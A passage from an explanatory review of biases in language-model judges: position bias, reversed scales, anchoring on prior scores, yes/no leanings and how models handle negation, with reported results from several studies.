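Xu and colleagues measure the preference for a position directly. Across their ten balanced orderings, a judge that gives every text a 4 picks each position 20% of the time, so any departure from 20% reflects position rather than leniency. They tested six open-weight judges on four datasets, including SummEval and HANNA, a set of 96 human-written stories rated on six criteria. The table gives the results for SummEval. It also shows how much the correlation with human scores improves when the judge's scores are averaged over the ten orderings instead of over ten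 runs of the ordinary list.

| Judge | Picked the first option | Picked the last option | Gain in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.083 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.018 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.011 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.027 |

The direction of the bias depends on the model. GPT-OSS-20B tends to pick the first option and Gemma-3-27B tends to pick the last, while GPT-OSS-120B shows almost no bias. Five of the six judges were least biased with three or five options and more biased with two or nine.

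In a list that runs from 1 to 5, a preference for the last line looks the same as a preference for the number 5. Such a preference would make Gemma-3-27B lean toward "excellent" in the normal rubric and toward "very poor" in the renumbered one, and an experimenter would conclude that it favors high numbers. Its successor, Gemma-4-31B, has the largest deficits of the open-weight judges in the reversal audit. Position bias may be part of the reason, although nobody has shown that the newer model has it. Position bias is a less likely explanation for GPT-OSS-120B, which chooses positions nearly evenly but has deficits on all five benchmarks.

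The order of the criteria can also affect scores. When a prompt asked for several scores at once, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. A developer who reverses the scale in such a prompt therefore needs to keep the criteria in the same order.

### What permuting the options gains

Averaging over different orders cancels position bias by construction, and it doesn't take all ten orderings to get most of the benefit. Xu and colleagues found that three orderings achieved 70% of the gain in correlation with human ratings, and five achieved 87%. Random orderings worked about as well as balanced ones. Running the list ten times in its ordinary order gave only 8% of the gain, because at temperature 0 the judge mostly gives the same answers each time.

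Averaging over the ten orderings beat repeating the ordinary list in eight of twelve comparisons, and the other four were inconclusive. Xu and colleagues conclude that permuting improves agreement with people only when the judge is strongly biased, but their results fit this conclusion poorly. Gemma-3-27B has by far the strongest bias on SummEval but gains less than Qwen3.5-9B. On HANNA, Gemma-3-12B has the second-strongest bias and gains nothing.

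Finer scores may account for some of the improvement. Ten varied verdicts can average 3.7 or 4.2, while ten nearly identical ones usually average to a whole number. Fractional scores can separate two texts that would otherwise tie, which can raise the correlation even if the judge is unbiased.

Ties could also help explain a more striking result. When the judges ranked four candidate answers to the same prompt, averaging over orderings produced a different winner from the ordinary list on 15% to 41% of prompts, and on 21% to 38% even for GPT-OSS-120B. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, several answers will often tie for first place, so a slight change in the average decides the winner. This affects a developer who trains on the top answer either way, but the figure overstates how often a judge reverses a clear preference.

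Rewording the prompt helped much less than permuting the options. Xu and colleagues measured the spread in preference across the five positions and tried five alternative prompts. An instruction to ignore the order left the spread at 99% of its original size, and a step-by-step check left it at 92%. Describing the scores in continuous prose instead of a list increased it to 121%. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it the most, to 66%.

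### Letters instead of numbers

Replacing the numbers with letters has no consistent benefit. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested grades from E to A on two benchmarks, FLASK (2,001 rated responses) and BiGGen-Bench. The letter grades raised DeepSeek-V3's correlation with human ratings on both, for instance from 0.519 to 0.535 on FLASK, but lowered Qwen3-8B's on both, for instance from 0.509 to 0.484 on BiGGen-Bench.

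*LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay by Padolsey, an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, reports a much larger difference. Judges rated the same item for sexism on a scale from 1 to 5 and on one from A to E, and the averages were 1.68 and 3.17. The essay specifies that A meant high sexism but does not define the ends of the number scale. It discusses scales on which a higher number is worse, so 5 presumably meant the most sexism.

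The essay also leaves out how the letters were converted to numbers. If A counted as 5, the average rating on the letter scale was 1.49 points more severe than on the number scale. If A counted as 1, the letter scale's 3.17 remaps to 2.83, and the gap is 1.15 points. The letter ratings were therefore more severe in either case. The result would reverse only if 1 had meant high sexism on the number scale, since 1.68 would then remap to 4.32.

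Padolsey suggests that models learn from star ratings and similar material that higher is better, which makes them less likely to give a high number to something bad. The low average on the number scale fits this explanation, but A is normally the best grade, so the same habit should also have made judges less likely to give an A for sexism. The order of the options may have contributed, since "high sexism" comes first in a list from A to E and last in a list from 1 to 5. The comparison covers a single item, and the essay doesn't give the number of ratings.

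### A score already in the prompt

In psychology, anchoring is when a number that a person has just seen pulls a later estimate towards it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested for it in eight judges. They wrote 20 tasks, such as summaries and code reviews, and had GPT-5.2 produce one competent but unexceptional answer to each. The judges rated every answer from 0 to 5 under three prompts. The first contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. The second added that the answer was a revision, and the third also included an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew the prior score at random from 0 to just under the acceptance threshold of 4.

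Four temperature settings and 100 calls per combination gave 192,000 evaluations, of which 185,271 returned a usable score. Compared with the plain prompt, the prompt with a prior score lowered ratings by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1. The drop was only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no detectable effect. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

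The number itself may not account for the whole drop. The prompt with a prior score differs from the plain one in several ways, and every prior score was a failing grade, so a judge might reasonably infer that someone had found a fault. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision and 4.36 when also shown a score. Its probability of starting the score with a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero, but it made practically no difference whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. If ratings were pulled toward the number, the higher prior score should have led to a higher rating. That did happen on one of the summaries, where GPT-4.1's rating rose by about 0.27 points for each additional point in the prior score.

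The same thing happens with categories instead of numbers. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify messages from a company's compliance system, which people had already sorted into three categories. On messages that an earlier classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 chose the right category 21.6% of the time, but 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label. Deference to an earlier verdict could explain both results.

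Telling the model to disregard earlier scores did not reliably help. With that instruction, the summary's rating no longer depended on the exact earlier score, but it still dropped by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. But on another set of compliance messages, the instruction eliminated the average loss of accuracy. The researchers say it is safest to leave irrelevant scores out of the prompt.

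A leftover score is especially risky when a developer reverses the scale. If a system stored a 4 when 5 was the best score, and the new rubric makes 1 the best, the 4 now means a poor reply instead of a good one. The developer has to delete the score or convert it to the new scale.

Example answers can have a similar influence. FLASK supplies a sample answer with a score of 5 for each task, and *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write and check samples with scores from 1 to 4. When the prompt included a sample with a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give scores close to the sample's. A sample with a 5 did not distort the scores in this way and gave some of the best agreement with people. A reversal test might not reveal this pull. If the experimenter correctly relabels a top sample from 5 to 1, a judge drawn to the sample's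 number moves toward "excellent" on both scales, which could hide part of a preference for high numbers.

### Separating the numbers from the order

An experimenter needs four versions of the rubric to tell whether a judge reacts to the numbers or to the order. They differ in whether a high number means good or bad, and in whether the best description comes first or last. The scores below are invented averages over a set of replies, after remapping.

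| Rubric | Meaning | List from top to bottom | Best description | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 = excellent | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | last | 4.2 |
| B | 5 = excellent | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | first | 4.0 |
| C | 1 = excellent | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | first | 3.3 |
| D | 1 = excellent | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | last | 3.7 |

Apart from noise, a judge that followed the descriptions would have the same average in every row. An experimenter who simply renumbers the usual list compares A with C, finds a drop of 0.9 points and attributes it to the numbers. The other two rubrics make it possible to divide up that drop:

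- Effect of the numbers: D − A = −0.5 when the best description is last, and C − B = −0.7 when it is first. The average is −0.6.
- Effect of the order: B − A = −0.2 when 5 is excellent, and C − D = −0.4 when 1 is excellent. The average is −0.3.
- Interaction: −0.7 − (−0.5) = −0.2. Reversing the numbers does more damage when the best description comes first.

The two averages always add up to the difference between A and C. Here the numbers account for two-thirds of the drop and the order for one-third.

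The direction in which the numbers run could also explain the interaction. This third feature, which the other two completely determine, is upward in A and C and downward in B and D. The upward lists average 3.75 and the downward ones 3.85. A judge that gives 0.1 points more when the numbers run downward would produce the same interaction of −0.2. Shuffled lists can help separate the two explanations, because in an order such as 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 the numbers neither rise nor fall throughout. Xu and colleagues' ten orderings would work if the experimenter ran them once with each meaning.

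Averages can also hide a judge's failure to notice that the scale was reversed. Suppose a judge gives an excellent reply 5 and a terrible one 1 on the normal scale. If it overlooks the reversal, it gives the same numbers again, which become 1 and 5 when converted back to the normal scale. Both verdicts are now backwards, but the average is still 3. A general lean toward high numbers would instead lower the average, because the converted scores fall for good and bad replies alike.

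The experimenter should therefore calculate the effects separately for good and poor replies, and run each rubric twice to measure the noise. The experimenter has to sort the replies using human ratings or known answers. If the judge's own scores under rubric A were used, some replies would land in the top group by luck and score lower on the next run, which would look like an effect of the scale.

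## Asking judges the opposite question

A developer can reverse a yes-or-no question by asking about the opposite property. A judge should sort replies into the same two groups whether it is asked "Is this reply unsafe?" or "Is this reply safe?" Judges often fail to do this, though how often depends on the judge and on how close the two questions are to exact opposites.

### What the "yes" rates should add up to

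Let P be the share of replies for which a judge answers "yes" to "Is it unsafe?", and Q the share for which it answers "yes" to "Is it safe?" If every reply is either safe or unsafe, a consistent judge answers "yes" to exactly one of the questions each time, so

P + Q = 1

Suppose P is 0.30 and Q is 0.55. A developer who asks the first question reports that 30% of the replies are unsafe. A developer who asks the same judge the second question about the same replies, and counts every "no" as unsafe, reports 45%. P and Q add up to 0.85. A sum below 1 indicates a rejection tendency, because the judge says "no" more often than a consistent judge could, and a sum above 1 indicates an agreement tendency.

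The sum shows how far the overall rate moves, but not how many individual verdicts contradict each other. If y is the share of replies that get "yes" to both questions and n the share that get "no" to both, then

P + Q − 1 = y − n

share of contradictions = y + n

In the example, n is 0.15 larger than y. If the judge never says "yes" to both questions, y is 0 and the judge contradicts itself on 15% of the replies. But y could also be 0.30 and n 0.45, which gives the same sum with contradictions on 75% of the replies. To find the actual rate, the experimenter has to compare the two answers for each reply.

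The sum is especially misleading for a judge that overlooks the negation and answers both questions as if they were the same. If it considers half the replies unsafe, P and Q are both 0.50. The sum is then 1, as it would be for a consistent judge, even though every pair of answers is contradictory. If it considers 30% unsafe, the sum is 0.60, which looks like a strong rejection tendency even though the judge has no preference for the word "no". Testing the judge on replies with known labels can distinguish the two problems. A judge that overlooks the negation says "yes" twice to unsafe replies and "no" twice to safe ones, while a judge with a rejection tendency says "no" twice to some of both.

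### Fourteen judges on four tasks

Hwang and colleagues put opposite questions to 14 judges, which had to give a one-sentence rationale before answering "yes" or "no". The tasks were:

- Truthfulness: is an answer truthful, or not truthful? (1,000 answers)
- Jailbreak detection: did a reply provide, or avoid, concrete guidance toward a prohibited goal? (300 replies)
- Toxicity: is a text toxic, or non-toxic? (1,000 texts)
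- Grammar: is a sentence grammatically correct, or incorrect? (1,000 sentences)

The table shows how often each judge contradicted itself by giving the same answer to both questions. The average gives the four tasks equal weight. The last column is calculated from the researchers' bias score, which weights each task by its size and equals half the distance between the sum and 1.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | P + Q |
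|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% | 1.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 41.1% | 7.4% | 22.6% | 23.7% | 1.044 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 7.4% | 2.8% | 9.8% | 8.0% | 1.023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.048 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.0% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 20.2% | 47.7% | 1.004 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% | 0.636 |
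| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3% | 32.7% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 16.7% | 0.942 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% | 0.929 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 10.5% | 10.0% | 8.3% | 4.1% | 8.2% | 1.026 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% | 1.044 |
| o4-mini | 8.6% | 11.7% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 7.6% | 0.981 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 10.2% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 7.6% | 0.989 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 0.983 |
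| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% | 0.972 |

No judge was fully consistent. The researchers ran identical prompts three times on GPT-5-mini, and its answers disagreed on only 0.8% of items, so random variation explains little of its 5.7% inconsistency rate. They did not run this check on the other judges.

The smallest judges contradicted themselves about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time. Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on two-thirds of the items even though its sum is almost exactly 1, so the sum alone would have made it look like one of the least biased judges. Larger models were usually more consistent, but Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity items, compared with 5.7% for the 7B version. The 14B model may often have read "non-toxic" as "toxic". Always answering "no" would also produce contradictions, but the model's sum is too close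 to 1 for that to explain all of them.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the direction of the bias depends on the model family. Llama models lean toward "yes" and OpenAI's toward "no", while Qwen models are split between the two. The evidence for Llama comes from the three larger models. The 1B model's lean amounts to about a dozen answers among some 2,100 contradictions, which is well within what chance would produce.

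Most of the stronger judges lean only slightly toward one answer, but these leans account for much of their inconsistency. Weighted by task size, GPT-5 gave contradictory answers on about 4.7% of items. Its sum of 0.972 implies that it answered "no" twice on about 3.7% and "yes" twice on about 1.0%. Llama 3.3 70B leans the other way, with "yes" twice on about 6.6% and "no" twice on about 1.8%. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama would therefore change which wording of the question yields a higher count of toxic text.

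The task also affects how judges answer. Relative to each judge's general lean, grammar and toxicity questions drew more "yes" answers, while truthfulness and jailbreak questions drew more "no" answers. Judges that overlook the negation could account for part of this, since they answer "yes" to both versions of the question where the property is common. Contradictions were most frequent on jailbreak detection (25.4% on average) and truthfulness (25.1%), but the small judges raise both averages. Among the four OpenAI models and the four open models with at least 32 billion parameters, the averages are 9.1% for jailbreak detection and 9.5% for truthfulness, compared with 6.1% for grammar and 4.2% for toxicity.

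A judge can understand both questions and still contradict itself. GPT-5 assessed a reply to a request for a video game that glorified violence against civilians. It said "yes" when asked whether the reply provided concrete guidance, and listed specific design elements. It also said "yes" when asked whether the reply avoided such guidance, because the description was only high-level. For a reply about stealing from a charity, it said "no" to both questions, first because the plan was too vague and then because it contained a specific tactic. Hwang and colleagues interpret this as justifying an answer after the fact. Each rationale fits its question, so GPT-5 seems to have understood the negation but changed its standard for what counts as concrete.

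### A lean toward "no"

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that models tested in English, German and Polish leaned toward answering "no", whether that answer expressed agreement or disagreement. Human survey respondents tend instead to agree with statements, a bias that models could plausibly have learned from human writing. The test used nearly 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026).

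A model that answers "no" when asked whether Anna should report her brother's tax fraud may favor inaction, or it may tend to answer "no" however the question is worded. Asking whether Anna should keep quiet separates the two, because a model that favors inaction should now answer "yes". *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas and found both tendencies in models. Models favored inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study with 490 participants, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", while people showed no such tendency. Those models' decisions therefore changed with the wording even when the physical action stayed the same.

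The exception is consistent with Hwang and colleagues' results, in which GPT-4o has the smallest lean of the four OpenAI models. 404 Media reports that Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, and on that basis suggest that companies may introduce or amplify the bias when they fine-tune models to behave well as chatbots. Hwang and colleagues did not test the cause, but they found that the lean differs between model families, which would also fit this explanation.

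In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, some models strongly favored "yes" and others "no", and the preference was still extreme in some current reasoning models. The paper points out that calibration, which works like the correction for favorite numbers, can often remove such preferences. Calibration could bring P + Q closer to 1, but it would not help a judge that overlooks the negation.

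### "Better" and "worse"

A judge that compares two texts faces the same problem when a developer asks for the worse one. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) call consistency under this reversal "negation invariance". If a judge answers A when asked which summary is more coherent, it should answer B when asked which is less coherent. The score is the percentage of pairs on which it does so, and guessing gives 50%.

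Ten models, all now old, compared summaries and scored between 48.9% (Llama 3 8B) and 84.9% (DeepSeek-V2). Reasoning before answering raised the score for five models and lowered it for the other five, including Phi-3-mini, which fell from 75.1% to 43.0%.

Position bias can distort this score in either direction. A judge that always answers A fails on every pair, while one that always answers A to "better" and B to "worse" gets a perfect score regardless of the texts. A similar pattern may have raised the score of Llama 2 13B, which was 84.0%. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, the model chose the same summary only 59.3% of the time, and it agreed with human raters on 58.3% of pairs.

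Liu and colleagues also found that training a model to pick the better text does not teach it to pick the worse one. They trained Llama 3 8B on people's comparisons of summaries, after flipping 10% of the labels to simulate noise. Training raised the model's agreement with people from 64.3% to 70.3% but lowered its negation score from 63.8% to 61.0%. Correcting the inconsistent labels and adding more comparisons left the negation score at 60.8%. It rose to 87.9% only when the training data also included negated comparisons, while agreement with people stayed at 69.7%. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge that is accurate on "Which is better?" will be equally accurate on "Which is worse?"

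The comparative word in a prompt can also bias the model toward answering with that word. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, wrote 300 arithmetic problems about two people, such as how long each spent on housework. Models had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first person's. Except in a neutral version, the prompts also included one of these words as a cue, either in a question or in a remark, such as a comment that someone often spends more.

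Since each problem has a correct answer, the researchers could measure errors in each direction. With the neutral prompt placed first, models answered "more" in 26% to 93% of the cases where it was wrong. Adding "more" to the prompt increased this error for most models, and adding "less" increased wrong "less" answers. With "equal" in the prompt, the rate of wrong "equal" answers reached 94%, although models had rarely made that error before. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were less affected than the smaller models. Reasoning step by step reduced the effect, especially when the model could write freely instead of filling in a fixed format.

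These models were solving problems, not grading answers, so the percentages do not apply directly to judges. But the experiment shows an influence separate from a preference for "yes" or "no", because neither word was an option. A judge asked which reply is "more harmful" might be influenced in the same way.

Wording also affects a model's benchmark results. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) measured social stereotyping with BBQ, a set of questions about two people that can't be answered from the accompanying text. On average, stereotyping was twice as strong when the question asked about an unfavorable quality as when it asked about a neutral or favorable one. On disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored 28.1 when asked about unfavorable qualities and −13.3 when asked about the others. A negative score means answers that go against the stereotype.

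The effect was reversed in open-ended conversation, where all eight models in the main test produced harmful responses more often when the prompt phrased a stereotype favorably. An unfavorable prompt may be easier to recognize as something to refuse. Not all of these differences are contradictions, because asking who is more emotional is not the exact opposite of asking who is more rational.

### Reversing a written criterion

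Many judges work through a list of criteria and decide whether a response satisfies each one. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed criteria that clinicians had written for HealthBench, a collection of health conversations. Mistral-7B, a small language model, wrote the reversed versions, and the researchers inspected them. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then assessed the same responses under the original and reversed criteria.

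If the criteria are true opposites, the verdict should change every time. It changed for only 16.8% of 1,000 responses from Gemma and 32.2% of those from Llama. The judge returned "not satisfied" both times for 82.4% of the Gemma responses and 64.7% of the Llama responses, and "satisfied" both times for only 0.8% and 3.1%. P + Q is therefore about 0.18 for Gemma and 0.38 for Llama, much lower than for any judge in Hwang and colleagues' study.

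That study included the same 7B model, which contradicted itself on 16.7% of items on average and had a sum of 0.94. The large difference suggests that the criteria or the procedure caused many of the failures in the HealthBench test. The reversed criteria may not have been exact complements. For example, one criterion might require a response to name a suitable drug, and its reversed version might require an unsuitable one. A response that names no drug satisfies neither, so "not satisfied" is correct both times.

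A second experiment shows that the judge also had trouble with the ordinary task. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion the same and had Mistral-7B write one response to satisfy it and another to violate it. Across 493 usable pairs, the judge accepted the good response and rejected the bad one 37.7% of the time. It did the opposite 17.8% of the time and gave both responses the same verdict 44.4% of the time.

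In other words, the judge accepted 59.4% of the responses that were supposed to satisfy the criterion and 39.6% of those that were supposed to violate it. A judge this poor at telling good responses from bad would fail a reversal test even if polarity had no effect on it. Part of the problem may be that Mistral-7B wrote some responses that did not satisfy or violate the criterion as intended.

The judge accepted about half the responses in this experiment, so it does not answer "not satisfied" by default. The first experiment may have produced many double rejections because ordinary responses did not address what either version of the criterion required.

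The published counts show that the judge's verdict under the original criteria gave practically no indication of its verdict under the reversed ones. For the Gemma responses, the judge accepted 13.3% under one version and 5.1% under the other. Unrelated verdicts with those acceptance rates would differ on 17.0% of responses, and the actual verdicts differed on 16.8%. For the Llama responses, the expected figure is 32.7% and the observed one 32.2%. A judge that answered as if the criteria were unchanged would have repeated its verdicts far more often, and one that correctly applied the reversed criteria would have repeated them far less often.

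Randomness probably contributed. The researchers list a temperature of 1.0 for all model queries, and they did not repeat identical prompts to measure the noise. The experiment gives good reason to distrust a 7B judge with machine-written reversals, but it doesn't measure how much damage the reversal itself did.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdict on a response using only the criterion. The classifiers scored 0.80 to 0.88, where guessing would score 0.50. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as not satisfied. The judge might be biased against negative wording, but criteria with those words could also be harder to satisfy.

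### Correct answers counted as contradictions

A researcher who tests opposite questions has to convert the answers before comparing them. The first version of the benchmark in *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, 2026) did not do this. It measured how often a judge gave the same verdict when the prompt was reworded. In four of the five prompts about factual accuracy, "yes" meant that the response was accurate, but the fifth asked whether the response contained errors, so "yes" meant that it was inaccurate. The benchmark therefore counted a judge as inconsistent when it correctly answered "yes" to one of the four and "no" to the fifth.

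Eight of the nine judges had an agreement rate of about 0.63, which a perfectly consistent judge could also get. Of the 125 pairs of prompts, 50 included the inverted question. A perfectly consistent judge would give opposite answers on those 50 pairs and agree with itself on the other 75, a rate of 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, which checked whether the prompts in each pair were equivalent, flagged six pairs for removal. If all six included the inverted question, the consistent judge's rate would be 75 out of 119, or 0.63.

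Once Bellibatlu corrected for the inversion, agreement rose to 1.00 for those eight judges and 0.88 for the ninth, a Mistral model. Before the correction, the Mistral model had looked like the most consistent judge, with agreement of 0.71. It had sometimes given the same word to opposite questions, and the faulty scoring counted those answers as consistent.

Bellibatlu took the near-identical scores as a sign of a problem, reasoning that an error rate that doesn't vary between models comes from the test, and has withdrawn the data behind the original figures. The corrected scores are therefore weak evidence that judges handle inverted questions well. The inverted prompt also explained what "yes" and "no" meant, which probably made it easier than the questions in Hwang and colleagues' study.

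The rebuilt benchmark has 880 items and 25 judges, and all its prompts ask in the same direction. Much like the reversal deficit, its measure compares agreement between two wordings with agreement between identical runs. Rewording the prompt reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for preference between two responses and 3.4 for relevance. The coherence loss shrinks to 7.4 points when the scores are reduced to high and low, so much of it comes from the five-point scale. Once the analysis allows for similarities between models from the same company, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceed Bellibatlu's two-point threshold for practical importance.

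Bellibatlu left out inverted questions, reasoning that they test comprehension while the benchmark is about equivalent wording. *JudgeSense* therefore no longer measures the effect of polarity, but its results can be compared with those from Hwang and colleagues' truthfulness task, because both use items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On these items, ordinary rewording lowered the *JudgeSense* judges' agreement by 5.7 points, and OpenAI's models contradicted themselves 5.6% to 8.6% of the time when asked the opposite question. For strong judges, negating the question may therefore be little more disruptive than rewording it. The comparison is rough, because the rebuilt benchmark includes no OpenAI models and the prompts differ. A proper test would give the same judge the original question twice, a reworded version and a negated version, and compare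 how much its answers change.

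## How models process negation and express a verdict

Suppose a judge calls the bleach reply safe when asked whether it is safe, and unsafe when asked whether it is unsafe. The second question may have changed the judge's assessment of the reply, or the judge may have kept the same assessment and chosen the wrong word to report it. A developer would need a better judge to fix a wrong assessment, but might fix a wrong report just by extracting the answer in another way. The two problems look the same in the judge's output, so researchers have also studied what happens inside the model.

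### Repeating the original answer

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to the second question. The researchers counted only the pairs where a model answered the ordinary question correctly. Llama 3.1 8B repeated that answer to the negated question in 71.1% of these pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna in 52.0%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7% and Gemma 3 27B in 37.4%.

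The more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer when it was supposed to avoid it. When models did change their answer, 87% to 98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city.

These rates are much higher than those for OpenAI's judges, which contradicted themselves 6% to 9% of the time on opposite yes-or-no questions. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the more usual question. "Is this reply unsafe?" is an ordinary question, so a judge is probably less likely to misread it.

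### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

How a question expresses negation can matter more than the negation itself. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* gave 29 models a premise such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party", followed by a question about what it implies. One version asked "Is it incorrect that Savir might be at the party?" and another asked "Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?" The literal answer to both is "no". Average accuracy was 52.3% when the question used a prefix ("incorrect", "invalid") and 33.6% when it used "not" ("not correct", "not valid").

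The gap was largest for some of the strongest models, tested with reasoning turned off where possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so these scores suggest that the models consistently interpreted the question differently.

"Is it not correct that he might come?" can also be read another way, since it often invites the listener to agree that he might. The paper acknowledges this ambiguity. Under that reading, every correct answer flips, and Sonnet scores about 82% and Opus about 79%, as good as their scores with the prefix. "Does it not follow that...?" has the same double meaning, and average accuracy on it was only 29.2%. Accuracy was 56.5% on "Is it not probable that...?", which also contains "not", so the word alone does not cause the low accuracy.

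A developer who wants to reverse a question should therefore ask whether a reply is "incorrect" rather than "not correct". Otherwise, a reversal test may count a reasonable answer as a contradiction.

### Disagreeing with "should not"

Scoring can also make a negation failure look worse than it is. In *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, Elkins and Chun (2026) presented 16 models with 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and has the chance to rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store".

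Four small open models in the paper, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, mostly disagreed with whatever the prompt proposed. They agreed 24% of the time when the proposal said "should" and 23% of the time when it said "should not". The paper reports these results as 24% and 77% endorsement of the action, because its score counts every disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. The higher figure therefore does not show that the models took a prohibition for permission.

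The two agreement rates add up to 0.47 instead of 1. The dilemmas have no known right answers, so they can't show whether the models tend to reject statements or overlook the "not". Larger models did something similar on the robbery dilemma, where the eight US commercial models agreed with "should rob" 40% of the time and with "should not rob" only 2% of the time. These rejections have little to do with the view that the robbery is permissible but not required, which could make it reasonable to reject both statements. Human annotators found that view in only one of the 198 responses they coded.

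For a revised version of the paper, the annotators also checked the endorsement score. Of 102 responses the score counted as endorsements, 39 were not, and in 25 of those the model's explanation opposed the action. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Elkins and Chun estimate that genuine support across all the models was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not". The models' answers do depend on the wording, but the estimates don't support the idea that a prohibition generally increases support for an action. The models were also asked for an opinion about someone else's conduct, so the results don't show whether a model would obey a prohibition addressed to it.

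In 13% of the coded responses, and 32% of those from the small open models, the explanation contradicted the decision. The response format required models to answer "agree" or "disagree" before writing any reasoning. The contradictions suggest that a model's one-word answer can differ from its assessment, but the explanation is also output and may not reflect that assessment any more faithfully.

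### Suppressing one answer and promoting another

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token (a word or part of a word) has a hidden state, a long list of numbers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and artificial neurons then transform it. The hidden state at the last position determines the next token. Researchers can test what a component contributes by changing its output and observing the answer.

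Yoon and colleagues used such tests to trace how Gemma 3 12B gets from "Madrid" to "Paris" when the question contains "not":

1. In the early layers, attention carries the negation from "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of".
2. In the middle layers, the negation reaches the last position, where it shifts the hidden state in much the same direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting the average shift brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.
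3. Attention heads that had been retrieving "Madrid" pay less attention to "Spain".
4. Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the category of cities.
5. Some neurons promote a favorite answer within that category, such as "Paris".

The model's standard alternative depends on the category and hardly at all on the answer it needs to exclude. Gemma therefore weakens "Madrid" and strengthens a standard alternative, rather than working out which cities remain once Madrid is ruled out. This fails when the standard alternative is itself the original answer, and the models did repeat their answers more often in such cases.

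When Gemma fails, the same changes occur but are weaker. When Gemma avoided the original answer, negation cut one head's attention to words such as "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%. When it repeated the answer, the same head started at 38.1% and still gave those words 17.2%. Yoon and colleagues then intervened in the failures, where the model by definition repeated its answer 100% of the time. Removing what the selected heads retrieved from those words lowered the repetition rate only to 94.9%. Doubling the change in the selected neurons lowered it to 58.6%, and doing both lowered it to 57.6%.

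The researchers attribute the failures mainly to weak suppression of the original answer, but their interventions suggest that promoting an alternative matters more, at least among the components they selected. More than half of the failures remained after both interventions, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

### Late layers that override the negation

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a competing process in six base models of about 7 billion parameters. Base models have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The test used 648 pairs of prompts with and without a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is an amphibian is a". For each prompt, the researchers compared the scores the model gave two possible next words, such as "frog" and "dog".

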